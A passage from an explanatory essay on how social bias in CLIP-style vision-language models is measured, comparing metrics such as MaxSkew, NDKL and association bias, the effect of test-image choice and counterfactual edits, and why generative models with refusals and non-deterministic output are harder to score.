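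Simple counts are even less reliable. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2021 audit by Wang and colleagues in which about 64% of the results showed men when CLIP searched COCO photographs with gender-neutral queries. In the COCO validation set that Smith and colleagues used, 70% of the images with a gender label show men, so picking at random would give the same share. Using a count of this kind, Smith and colleagues found a stronger skew towards men in a random ordering than in CLIP's results.

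### Rankings that change with the subject

*From Global to Local* suggests that the choice of images can matter even when a developer only wants to choose the less biased of two models and tests both on the same images. It compares 29 CLIP models on PHASE, a set of 4,614 web photographs of people with annotations for gender, skin tone and other attributes. For every photograph, the researchers checked whether the right caption was among the model's top five, and they counted a model as biased if its success rate differed between groups of people. They then clustered the photographs in each model's embedding space and kept five clusters that were similar across all 29 models. The table shows how well the ranking of models on each cluster agreed with the ranking on the whole set, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

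| Photographs | Gender bias | Skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs are statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole set had the highest on photographs of guitars.

Some of this disorder is probably noise, since the researchers accepted groups as small as 100 photographs. If 50 of them show men and 50 show women, and a model finds the right caption half the time, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of ten percentage points. The models share part of that error because they were tested on the same photographs, but the rest can easily change their ranking. One check would be to rank the models on half of the sports photographs and see whether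 the order holds on the other half. Without it, it is hard to tell how much of the disorder comes from biases that vary by subject and how much comes from small samples.

### Changing the background

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, altered the photographs instead of sorting them. They used PHASE, MIAP, COCO-gender and FACET. First they measured how well gender could be predicted from a person's surroundings, using equal numbers of men and women. A classifier given only a list of the objects in a photograph guessed the gender correctly 71–81% of the time, depending on the dataset. One given the photograph with the person blacked out was correct 58–66% of the time. Lighting revealed almost nothing about gender in three of the four datasets.

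They then changed one feature at a time, at three strengths. They shifted the colours or the brightness, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or blurred the background, while keeping the people recognisable. Even after the strongest changes, human viewers' answers matched the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time. The researchers ran searches such as "a photo of a doctor" on five CLIP-type models, including one SigLIP model, and computed MaxSkew for the top 1,000 results. They asked six generative models questions such as whether the person in the image was selfish, and took the difference in the percentage of "yes" answers between images of men and images of women.

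Weak changes shifted the bias scores by up to about 175% in the generative models and 43% in the CLIP-type models. Under strong blurring, the figure for the CLIP-type models reached 51%. After weak blurring, SigLIP's top ten results for "a photo of an unkind person" shared only one photograph with the original ten.

The two families have different metrics, and the generative scores start out very small, so these results don't show that generative models are four times as sensitive. The 175% figure comes from mPLUG-Owl3, which went from answering "yes" 0.9 percentage points more often for women to 2.5 points more often. Across all the tests, features that revealed more about gender tended to cause larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.54 for the CLIP-type models and 0.31 for the generative ones. Hirota and colleagues suggest that CLIP models may rely more on such features, but the difference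 in metrics makes this comparison doubtful too.

The full results also show that blacking out objects and blurring backgrounds had opposite effects, which the percentages obscure. Blacking out 10% of the objects lowered the average MaxSkew of all five CLIP-type models on all four sets, while weak background blurring raised it in all 20 cases. If objects and backgrounds both inflated the score, like the kitchen, removing either should have lowered it. Perhaps blurring leaves only the person sharp, so the embedding depends more on them. Sharp backgrounds would then have been hiding some of the bias.

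The bias score can shift by a large percentage even when gender and the altered feature are unrelated. Hirota and colleagues argue that changing a feature unrelated to gender should barely move the score, so a large shift points to a spurious link. But their derivation assumes that the altered photographs have the same overall mix of the feature as the originals, which isn't true when every background is blurry. Suppose men and women appear equally often in kitchens. If blurring halves all the scores from the model that scores women 0.1 lower everywhere, the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, a shift of 50%, although location and gender are unrelated.

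Blacking out objects in FACET also changed the bias rankings, moving one generative model, Qwen2-VL, from least biased to second most biased. The rankings of CLIP-type models were more stable on COCO-gender, where weak blurring left their order unchanged and stronger blurring only swapped models next to each other in the ranking. Larger models may not solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) found that performance departs further from the usual scaling laws when a test has two misleading cues, such as background and a nearby object, instead of one.

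### Balanced sets

A balanced set of test images would help, but it needs more than equal numbers of men and women, as the COCO scores show. The gap in the kitchen example disappears only when men and women appear equally often in each location. With 20 types of scene, two genders, seven races and eight age bands, there are 2,240 combinations. Fifty photographs of each would make 112,000, without accounting for clothes or colours. Hirota and colleagues consider a complete balance infeasible because nobody has labelled most of the relevant features. They also warn against removing too much. A stethoscope may be correlated with gender in a set of photographs but is also a good reason to label someone a doctor.

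Cropping photographs to the face removes most of the surroundings, but Smith and colleagues object that the results are a poor guide to how a model treats ordinary photographs. Cropped faces also still differ in ways other than gender, race and age. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* tested CLIP on 18,000 artificial faces in which one feature varied at a time. Smiling changed CLIP's scores for traits such as warmth more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. If one group smiles more in a set of photographs, a measured difference between groups may therefore be due to smiling.

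Uncontrolled photographs can hide a bias as well as create one. With the artificial faces, CLIP's competence scores for Black women fell steeply with age, but this trend was much less clear with the photographs in FairFace and UTKFace. The researchers tested only one version of CLIP and caution against generalising to others.

### Counterfactual images

Those artificial faces are an example of counterfactual images, which differ in one chosen attribute and are otherwise as alike as possible. Testing the two imaginary models with such images gives the right answer, 0 for one and −0.10 for the other, however many women are in kitchens, but the images are hard to make.

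Smith and colleagues edited 3,973 COCO photographs to produce a male and a female version of each, changing only the area around the person. For the top 25 results, CLIP's MaxSkew was 0.26 on a gender-balanced set of the original photographs and 0.23 on the edited pairs. Across five CLIP-type models, MaxSkew ranged from 0.22 to 0.28 on the balanced originals and from 0.22 to 0.24 on the edited pairs. Smith and colleagues conclude that measured gender bias comes largely from things such as the background.

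The narrower range suggests that backgrounds had exaggerated the differences between models. But a model that responded only to the background would rank the two versions of each photograph side by side, giving 13 of one gender and 12 of the other in the top 25 and a MaxSkew of about 0.04. CLIP's MaxSkew of 0.23 corresponds to one gender taking about 63% of the places. Most of this skew must come from inside the edited area, either from gender itself or from clothes and other details that the editing software changed along with it. Smith and colleagues warn that an instruction to make someone more feminine might also add pink clothes.

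Images generated from scratch have similar problems. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) note that changing "Hispanic female" to "Asian male" in a prompt may also change the background. They used a technique that carries over much of the layout from one image to the next. They generated 5.4 million images and kept about 171,000. One filter removed sets of images in which CLIP could not detect the intended race, gender or physical characteristic often enough. In a sample they checked by hand, this filter raised the proportion of accurate images from 90.8% to 97.5%. However, CLIP was also one of the six models tested on the resulting images, and it had one of the two lowest overall skews. It isn't clear whether the filter contributed to that result.

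Editing tools have since improved. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned 48 photographs of people at work into 480 by changing the race and gender of the face while keeping clothes, pose and background. The answers of the five generative models they tested still differed between groups. The models tended to choose the man when asked who earned more, and the woman when asked whom they would feel safer approaching. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model had refused to answer.

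Even with perfect counterfactual images, the newspaper could test only whether the model responds to a person's apparent group. It could not tell whether a search of its archive for "cook" returns mostly women, because that also depends on where its photographers took pictures of women.

### Reporting more than one number

A developer could also report scores for several sets of images, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did with their three, but if the scores differed, the developer could advertise only the most flattering one. Reporting scores by setting would be more useful. Anyone who knows that the first model gives 0.6 in kitchens and 0.2 in offices can work out the gap for their own collection by counting the kitchens and offices in it. However, this works only for settings that somebody thought to separate, and small categories give noisy results, as the guitar photographs may have done.

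Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing a model's sensitivity to altered images next to its bias score. They consider a model with a score of 0.05 and an average shift of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with 0.03 and 50%. But even if the second model's score rises by half, it is only 0.045, still below the first model's original score. They suggest combining the two figures by multiplying the bias score by $1+\alpha\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the relative shift and $\alpha$ is a weight chosen by the user. This favours the first model only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. Relative shifts also become huge when the original score is near zero, so the researchers excluded such cases. Publishing the highest and lowest scores across all altered versions would avoid both problems.

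### Is the difficulty a shared one?

Generative models have the same problem, and their scores also changed in the 2025 experiments. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) note that a chatbot can describe photographs of men and women differently because kitchen utensils tend to appear with women. To reduce the influence of such objects, they present a photograph as a picture of the user and ask for a story about an imaginary person, a test that can't be used on CLIP because it doesn't generate text. Characters in the stories were more often mechanics if the user looked male and nurses if the user looked female.

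The 2024 argument is therefore right that contrastive models share a real difficulty with other multimodal systems, but studying it in contrastive models takes less computation. The 2025 experiments used the original and 12 altered versions of each photograph. For the 10,862 photographs taken from PHASE, that requires about 141,000 runs of CLIP's image encoder, regardless of how many searches follow. Asking a generative model all 81 questions about the same images requires 11.4 million answers. Once the embeddings exist, a researcher can also change the proportion of women in kitchens and recompute the gap without running the model again.

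Rescoring a model on different images takes little compute and shows how much its bias score depends on them, but it can't supply the missing inference distribution. The people who deploy the model can supply it. A newspaper, for example, can run the test on its own archive and its record of what staff search for.

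## Competing definitions of bias

If the newspaper runs that test, it will have a score for every pairing of a photograph with a search term, but it must still decide what to calculate from those scores. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues count the lack of a well-established definition of bias among the difficulties that contrastive models share with other multimodal systems. Many candidate definitions exist, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions from the same scores.

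### Shares and associations

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define four quantities, two for training data and two for a model, including the association bias formula given earlier. In the table, $s_k$ is 1 if an image shows someone from group $k$ and 0 otherwise, $y_r$ is 1 if label $r$ applies to the image and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_k$ is the target share for group $k$. As before, $f$ is the model's probability, here for group $k$ or label $r$.

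| | In the data | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Representation bias | $\max_k \lvert \pi_k-\mathbb{E}[s_k]\rvert$ | $\max_k \lvert \pi_k-\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)]\rvert$ |
| Association bias | $\max_{k,r} \lvert \mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\rvert$ | $\max_{k,r} \lvert \mathbb{E}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=0]\rvert$ |

Representation bias is zero when every group has its target share. If the target is half men and half women, and 80% of the images show men, the bias in the data is 0.30. For a model, the average probability it assigns to a label such as "man" replaces the share of images that show men.

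Association bias is zero when each label is equally common, or has the same average score, inside and outside each group. This extends demographic parity, the equal-outcomes criterion from the loan example. The two biases can occur separately. A dataset that is 80% men has no association bias for the label "doctor" if 5% of the men and 5% of the women are doctors. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women does have association bias for that label if all the doctors are men.

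Association bias is a difference between two rates, so rare labels hardly affect it. If one in a thousand images of men shows a bricklayer and no image of a woman does, the gap is only 0.001, even though every bricklayer pictured is a man. A label that applies to 50% of the men and 45% of the women has a gap fifty times as large.

### Differences in accuracy

Performance disparity is a difference between groups in how well the model does its task, so a model is fair if it is equally accurate for everyone. *From Global to Local* calls this "demographic parity", the term that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use for the idea behind association bias. Anyone comparing the two papers has to look at the formulas. In *From Global to Local*, $r_a$ is the rate at which the model finds the right caption for images of group $a$, $m$ is the number of groups, and the disparity is

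$$\sum_a p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{1/m},\qquad p_a=\frac{r_a}{\sum_b r_b}.$$

Success rates of 60% and 40% give a disparity of 0.020, and so do rates of 6% and 4%, because the formula uses only the ratio between the rates. It also doesn't show which group did better.

A tester who uses many labels must also decide how to combine the gaps. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports gender gaps in equal opportunity, a criterion that compares groups only among people for whom a label is correct. For one CLIP model tested on FACET, the average gap across labels was 9.3 and the largest was 48.9.

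*Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (2024) points out that accuracy is also limited because it treats all wrong answers alike. If a model mislabels a tenth of the male doctors as surgeons and a tenth of the female doctors as nurses, its performance disparity is zero.

### Rankings

The usual measures for image search come from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed them for LinkedIn, where recruiters search for candidates. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, applied them to CLIP. If group $a$ has a share $p_{a,k}$ of the top $k$ results and ought to have a share $q_a$, then

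$$\text{Skew}_a@k=\ln\frac{p_{a,k}}{q_a},\qquad \text{MaxSkew}@k=\max_a \text{Skew}_a@k.$$

A result is fair if every group has its desired share, which makes MaxSkew zero. In an example from Geyik and colleagues, 32,000 men and 48,000 women are qualified for a job, so the desired shares are 40% and 60%, but the top 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. The skew is ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 for men and ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 for women. MaxSkew is therefore 0.29, which looks small even though men have only half their desired share. Geyik and colleagues also define MinSkew, the lowest skew of any group, which is −0.69 here.

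MaxSkew can miss even more when there are more groups. If a search leaves out one of seven equally common races and returns the other six equally often, MaxSkew is only ln(7/6), or 0.15. Its maximum also depends on the number of groups. With equal target shares, the maximum is ln 2 = 0.69 for two groups and ln 7 = 1.95 for seven. Berg and colleagues found a MaxSkew of 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race in one CLIP model, and concluded that its racial bias was more than twice its gender bias. As a fraction of the maximum, though, the figure for race (28%) is lower than the figure for gender (34%).

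MaxSkew depends on $k$ and ignores the order within the top $k$ results. Normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL, covers a whole list of $n$ results. Let $D_i$ be the mix of groups in the first $i$ results and $D$ the desired mix. Then

$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_a D_i(a)\ln\frac{D_i(a)}{D(a)},\qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

The inner sum measures how far the first $i$ results depart from the desired mix, and the weights make early positions count more. A fair list has the desired mix however far down a user reads. Geyik and colleagues note that NDKL is harder to interpret than skew and does not show whether men or women are under-represented.

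### Comparing embeddings directly

The embedding association test uses neither a softmax nor a ranking. It imitates the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times how quickly people pair a social group with positive or negative words. Let $X$ and $Y$ be embeddings for two groups, such as photographs of women and of men, and let $A$ and $B$ be embeddings of pleasant and unpleasant words. As Ghate and colleagues write it, the association of one embedding $w$ and the effect size $d$ are

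$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b),\qquad d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}.$$

A model is fair if $d$ is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation makes $d$ a measure of how consistent a difference is more than how large it is. If $s$ is 0.002 for every woman and 0 for every man, $d$ is about 2, the maximum for groups of equal size. But with one pleasant and one unpleasant word as labels, and CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the same scores give "pleasant" a probability of 55% for women and 50% for men.

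Researchers disagree about whether this test suits contrastive models. Berg and colleagues found that the sign of its result differed between FairFace and UTKFace and could flip with small changes to the wording. They call the test inappropriate and prefer MaxSkew and NDKL, although their MaxSkew for one model also varied between the datasets, from 0.233 on FairFace to 0.034 on UTKFace. Ghate and colleagues still used the test to study 131 models. They replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures with ones that people had rated, but this reduced the variance of the effect sizes only from 0.62 to 0.59. However, some of that variance must reflect real differences between models.

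### Twenty scores for "doctor"

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a model scores ten photographs of men and ten of women for the label "doctor". Five men get 0.8, the other five get 0.2, and all ten women get 0.5. Half the people of each gender are doctors, and the male doctors are the men who scored 0.8. The target for the rankings is equal shares of men and women.

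| Measure | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias (difference in mean score) | 0 | neither |
| Embedding association test, using the scores as $s(w)$ | 0 | neither |
| MaxSkew@5 | 0.69 | men |
| MaxSkew@10 | 0 | neither |
| MaxSkew@15 | 0.29 | women |
| NDKL, all 20 results | 0.32 | not indicated |
| Accuracy | 100% for men, 50% for women | men |

Both groups have a mean of 0.5, so the gap is zero. But the top five results are all men, so men's share is twice what it should be, and the natural log of that ratio is 0.69. The next ten results are all women, so women hold two thirds of the top fifteen places. The model also separates the male doctors perfectly from the other men, but the women all have the same score, so it can't distinguish the doctors among them. Any cut-off gives all the women the same label, which is wrong for half of them.

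For comparison with the NDKL of 0.32, even a list that alternates between men and women scores 0.10, because the first result on its own can't be half male and half female.

A picture editor who looks at the first five results sees no women. For software that adds up scores over thousands of photographs, the equal means may matter more. The twenty numbers are compatible with either use, so they don't show which measure is right.

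### The principle of indifference

Measuring representation bias in a model requires a target share. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues base theirs on the principle of indifference, citing a 2019 article by Benjamin Eva in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Under this principle, someone with no evidence favoring one possibility over another should consider them equally probable. If an image contains no relevant evidence about gender, a model offered "man" and "woman" should assign each a probability of 50%.

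To test this, they averaged CLIP's probability of "man" minus its probability of "woman" over the 8,000 ImageNet photographs, most of which show no people. With two labels, this difference is twice the departure of the average probability of "man" from 50%. For example, an average of 60% for "man" gives a difference of 0.20 and a representation bias of 0.10.

Two later papers with some of the same authors count images instead of averaging probabilities. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) report that SigLIP models scored "Male" higher than "Female" for between 83% and 88% of images, across three model sizes and three dataset sizes. Tschannen and colleagues subtract 50% from the percentage of images, so their figure of 35.5% for one SigLIP model means that it scored "men" higher for 85.5% of them.

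Counting how often a model ranks a label first and averaging the label's probability can give opposite results. Suppose a model gives "man" a probability of 51% on six images out of ten and 10% on the other four. It ranks "man" first on 60% of the images, but its average probability for "man" is about 35%.

Averaging can also make a model look indifferent when it isn't. A model could give "man" 90% for every picture of a car and 10% for every picture of a handbag. If the collection has equal numbers of each, the model's representation bias is zero, although it isn't indifferent on any image. Averaging the absolute difference from 50% on each image would reveal this.

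The principle of indifference also has an old problem in philosophy, since the probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides up the possibilities. It gives female labels a total of 50% when the labels are "man" and "woman", but 67% when "girl" is added. The wording of the labels may matter too. If every image's cosine similarity to "man" is 0.01 higher than to "woman", CLIP gives "man" 73% on every image, and this could come from the word's older sense of "human being" as easily as from a stereotype about cars.

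A more basic dispute is over what counts as relevant evidence. If most people photographed with racing cars are men, "man" is usually the right guess for a driver in a helmet. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues treat the link between cars and men as a stereotype, so they don't count the car as a reason to prefer either label. When the driver's gender is hidden, ignoring the car is a moral judgement about which true correlations a model may use. When the car is empty, the correct answer is "neither", which isn't an option in the test. The argument for equal scores is then practical, because a search for "man" shouldn't rank cars higher than a search for "woman" does.

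### A measure that had to change

*CLIP the Bias* formally defines association bias as a maximum over groups and labels. In the empty-string test for CLIP, however, the researchers averaged the gaps over all occupations. For SigLIP, whose probabilities aren't calibrated, they switched to man-woman pairs of photographs and reported the largest gap. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images that a model gives a 70% probability of showing a nurse do show one.

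The new test avoids the calibration problem because it uses only the order of the two scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the result unchanged. Before any data balancing, the largest gap for any occupation on FairFace was 38.8 percentage points, meaning SigLIP scored the same gender higher in about 69% of pairs for that occupation.

One drawback of ignoring the size of the scores is that it can reverse which group appears favoured. Suppose nine men score 0.40 for "nurse", one man scores 1.00 and ten women score 0.45. The men's average is 0.46, so the difference in means slightly favours men. But the woman scores higher in 90% of random man-woman pairs, a gap of 80 percentage points in favour of women. It also isn't obvious that CLIP's probabilities are calibrated for this purpose, since it is hard to say what "a 70% chance of a nurse rather than an empty text" would mean.

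Wang and colleagues changed the measure again, which makes three versions from overlapping groups of researchers.

| Model | Choice | How they summarise the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 2024 | an occupation or the empty string, for one image | average over occupations |
| SigLIP, 2024 | an image of a man or of a woman, for one occupation | largest gap |
| SigLIP, 2025 | two labels, such as "secretary" and "manager", for one image | five pairs shown separately |

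Each version works for comparing two similar models, which is how the researchers used it. But these figures can't show whether SigLIP has more association bias than CLIP.

### Disagreements in published results

Berg and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on FairFace photographs to reduce gender bias, then tested it on UTKFace. MaxSkew@1000 fell by 37%, but NDKL rose by 17%. Both measures started low, at 0.034 and 0.014, so the absolute changes were small. The same type of training reduced the share of white faces given crime-related labels from 26.9% to 14.9% but raised the share given non-human labels from 0.2% to 0.8%.

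*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) reports a similar case with medical images. Fine-tuning BLIP-2, a model that connects an image encoder to a language model, made predictions from its image features more accurate in the tests for race, gender and ethnicity, but its gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds widened overall. The results varied a lot between runs, so the conflict may be partly noise.

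Wang and colleagues report that increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples reduced performance disparity but not representation or association bias. The reduction was modest: the gap by region fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points across all three model sizes, while the gap by income fell for two and rose for one. SigLIP 2 showed roughly the reverse pattern. Its representation bias dropped from 35.5% to 7.3%, but Tschannen and colleagues saw little or no improvement in the gaps by income and region.

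These last two results don't quite prove that the definitions conflict, because the tests also covered different subjects. The performance tests compared incomes and regions, using photographs of household items and other objects, while the other tests concerned gender. More data may help with unfamiliar household goods but not with gender stereotypes, whichever formula one applies. Comparing the same models' accuracy for men and women would help separate the two explanations.

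### Which associations are legitimate

Researchers have to judge which labels ought to be independent of a group, because no formula determines this. If "father" is on the list of labels, a model that recognises fathers has a large association bias, since it gives the label almost only to men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues want a model to be able to tell "father" from "mother", so they restrict the labels to occupations. They also checked that balancing the data had not made their models measurably worse at telling "man" from "woman".

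Berg and colleagues also accept some historical associations, such as men in the results for "19th century dockworker". They assume that other queries, such as "a good person", are neutral and that their results shouldn't depend on demographic group, but they acknowledge that this simplifies deep ethical disagreements. Their list of neutral queries is open to argument. For example, they tried to leave out words connected with facial expressions but included "friendly", which many people would judge by a smile.

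### Equal shares or real ones

The target share is a separate choice. Geyik and colleagues say that it could come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. For CLIP, *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) gives every group an equal target, whereas *From Global to Local* uses each group's share of the images in the test. With LinkedIn's example of 40% qualified men and 60% qualified women, the two rules give these results for a list of 100 candidates:

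| Men in top 100 | Women in top 100 | MaxSkew, target 40/60 | MaxSkew, target 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.18, favouring women |
| 45 | 55 | 0.12, favouring men | 0.10, favouring women |
| 50 | 50 | 0.22, favouring men | 0 |

In the middle row, the same list is biased towards men under one target and towards women under the other.

Matching the collection isolates the model's contribution. In COCO, where 70% of the gender-labelled images show men, a long random list has a skew of about 0.34 under an equal target, all of it from the collection. But users see the same list whatever caused the skew. Berg and colleagues warn that search results can influence how recruiters judge people's suitability for a job, which is a reason to prefer equal shares even in an unequal profession. A third option is to match the shares in the profession itself. If 10% of a country's nurses are men,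 results with 10% men are accurate but also repeat the pattern that puts men off nursing. Berg and colleagues conclude that the desired shares depend on the context in which people build or use the model.

### Whose categories

Most of these measures also need someone to put people into groups. *CLIP the Bias* labels the training data with an image classifier and with a program that searches captions for certain words, and the two can disagree. In one example, the caption describes a male doctor asleep on a couch, but the classifier's label is "perceived woman". The paper suggests testing on Casual Conversations, a dataset in which people state their own categories.

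Perceived categories make sense for some purposes, because a model that receives only pixels can discriminate only on appearance, and so can a user looking at search results. However, annotators may rely on the stereotypes that the test is meant to detect, for example by labeling someone in a nurse's uniform as a woman. Self-identified categories avoid this problem and are needed to find out whether a model misdescribes people whose appearance doesn't match others' expectations. Neither approach helps people whom the list of categories leaves out. Berg and colleagues call their own use of two genders a harmful assumption, and UTKFace groups Latino and Middle Eastern people under "Others".

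Testing one attribute at a time can hide a bias. If ten search results show five young women and five old men, gender and age are each balanced. But the results include no old women or young men, so MaxSkew across the four combinations is ln 2 when each has an equal target.

### When the association is flattering

Ghate and colleagues set up their gender test so that $d$ is positive when a model associates women with pleasant things more than it does men, because earlier research found the same association in people and in text. A positive value therefore indicates agreement with a known stereotype and does not measure who suffers from it. Their age test uses the same convention, with an expected stereotype that favours the young. The models' associations matched this stereotype in text and tended to reverse it in images.

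Under a strict rule of equal association, a model is biased against men if it associates women more strongly with pleasant words, because any difference in association counts as bias. Someone more concerned with disadvantage might object to an unpleasant association with women but accept a pleasant one. However, pleasant associations can also restrict people. A model that links women with kindness may rank them lower in a search for "a tough negotiator", so a single average over pleasant words doesn't show which group benefits.

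A related limitation of MaxSkew is that it doesn't account for whether a high ranking helps or harms a group. Geyik and colleagues describe it as the largest unfair advantage, which fits a search for job candidates but not a search for "a photo of a criminal". Averaged over queries, MaxSkew is the same for a model that ranks men first for both "smart" and "criminal" as for one that ranks men first for "smart" and women first for "criminal".

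### Many measures from one set of scores

Competing definitions of bias might seem to make contrastive models a worse testbed. If researchers don't agree on how to measure bias, one can report that a remedy works and another that it fails, and a company can publish whichever result it likes.

Ordinary classifiers also have precise definitions of fairness that contradict each other, so moving to a different kind of model would not remove the disagreement. Suppose 80% of one group of loan applicants would repay and 50% of another would. A bank that correctly predicts who will repay, and lends only to them, satisfies equalized odds. But it approves 80% of one group and 50% of the other, which violates demographic parity. The contrast that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues draw with ordinary classifiers is therefore less sharp than it looks.

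Contrastive models make such conflicts easier to examine. Once a researcher has embedded a set of photographs and texts, they can compute association bias, MaxSkew, NDKL and the embedding association test from the same similarities. To measure representation bias, they need only a few more texts, such as "man" and "woman", and to measure performance disparity, they need correct labels. If two measures disagree, the researcher can hold the model, images and wording fixed and trace the conflict to particular scores, as with the twenty for "doctor". Comparing separate papers rarely allows this, because they usually differ in several of these respects.

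Comparing measures can settle technical questions, such as whether a remedy evened out the averages but left the top results unbalanced. If every measure changes in the same direction, it can also show that a conclusion doesn't depend on the definition. It can't show which measure best predicts harm, because that requires evidence about what happens to the people in the photographs and to those who use the results. Some disputes are also about values. Girrbach and colleagues cite Dehouche, who concludes that fairness depends on the application and that developers should neutralise specific stereotypes at the point of use. The newspaper could follow that advice and calculate every measure for its archive, but its editors would still have to decide how many of the doctors on the first page of results should be women.

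## Why contrastive models are easier to measure than generative ones

The arithmetic, at least, would be quick for the newspaper, because it could compute any of these measures from the same stored embeddings. This convenience is the third premise of the 2024 argument by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who call contrastive models "more amenable to analysis than generative models" but don't explain why.

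Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model associates nursing with women. With CLIP, they embed the word "nurse" and a set of photographs labelled by gender, then compare the word's average similarity to each gender's photographs. With a chatbot, they have to write a question, choose an answer format, set the temperature (how random the output is) and collect answers, perhaps several per photograph. A person or another model then has to interpret each answer, and some will be refusals.

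CLIP seems easier to measure than a generative model because its scores are repeatable, it scores every label, it doesn't sample its output, no second model has to interpret the results, it can't produce a refusal, and its embeddings can be reused. A generative model can match some of these advantages, depending on who is testing it and what they ask.

### What one comparison costs

Girrbach and colleagues tested contrastive and generative models on the same 3,710 social categories. Testing CLIP on these categories with 1,000 photographs takes 4,710 encoder runs and yields 3.71 million similarity scores.

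The researchers generated 100 pictures per category with each of two versions of Stable Diffusion, 742,000 in all. Each picture takes many denoising steps. A detection program then checked that exactly one person was visible, and InternVL3, a vision-language model, labelled the person's gender. When too few pictures passed, the researchers generated more, up to 500 per category.

Even then, 100 pictures give only a rough estimate. If a model draws women half the time, the share of women in 100 pictures has a standard error of five percentage points. Halving that error for every category would take nearly three million usable pictures. CLIP's results also have sampling error because the photographs are a sample, but doubling the number of photographs adds only 1,000 encoder runs across all categories.

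The CLIP test measures how closely existing photographs of men and women match a word, while the Stable Diffusion test measures whom the model draws when the prompt doesn't specify gender. The CLIP test also needs photographs with gender labels. For one of their three photograph collections, Girrbach and colleagues took these labels from three generative models and kept mainly the cases where all three agreed. A second model can therefore affect a CLIP test too, but it only has to label the photographs once, and the same labels can be used for every later comparison.

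### Getting the same answer twice

A chatbot often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it chooses the most probable token at every step. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. If this changes one token, every token after it can change as well.

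Software that avoids this problem produced 1,000 identical texts, but more slowly. *GYROval* puts the loss of speed at roughly 33%, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports 61.5% for an early implementation. Only someone who runs the model can choose to use this software, so people who use a company's hosted model have to accept whatever the server does.

The same rounding differences presumably affect CLIP's encoders, but they don't compound, because CLIP doesn't generate text token by token. A change in the sixth decimal place of a similarity score can at most swap the ranks of two photographs whose scores were nearly equal.

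Temperature zero can also distort a bias score. Suppose a chatbot would answer "nurse" with a probability of 55% for women and 45% for men. At temperature zero, it would answer "nurse" for every woman and no man, so a 10-point gap would become a 100-point gap. If the probabilities were 90% and 60%, it would answer "nurse" for everyone, and a 30-point gap would disappear.

### Models that decline to answer

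In their 2026 study of guardrails, Hirota and colleagues drew 300 random prompts from each of four bias benchmarks for generative models. In these benchmarks, a model is given pictures of people and asked, for example, who is more intelligent or whether someone is a CEO or a secretary. The researchers checked every response by hand. The table shows the percentage they counted as refusals.

| Model | Pairs | ModScan | SBBench | VLA-gender |
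|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35 | 94 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma3-27B | 41 | 61 | 80 | 86 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61 | 63 | 80 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 49 | 83 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

On VLA-gender, this leaves about nine usable answers from GPT-5 and six from Claude. The first three models in the table are open-weight (anyone can download them), so the problem isn't limited to commercial products. All five date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

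Hirota and colleagues count any answer that can't be used to compare groups, such as "Unsure", as a refusal. In *Melange* (2026), another benchmark for models that take images as input, the fairness score is the share of responses that choose a neutral option such as "unknown". A model that answered "unknown" to everything would have a refusal rate of 100% by the first definition and a perfect fairness score by the second. The second seems closer to the truth when the question is which of two strangers is more intelligent.

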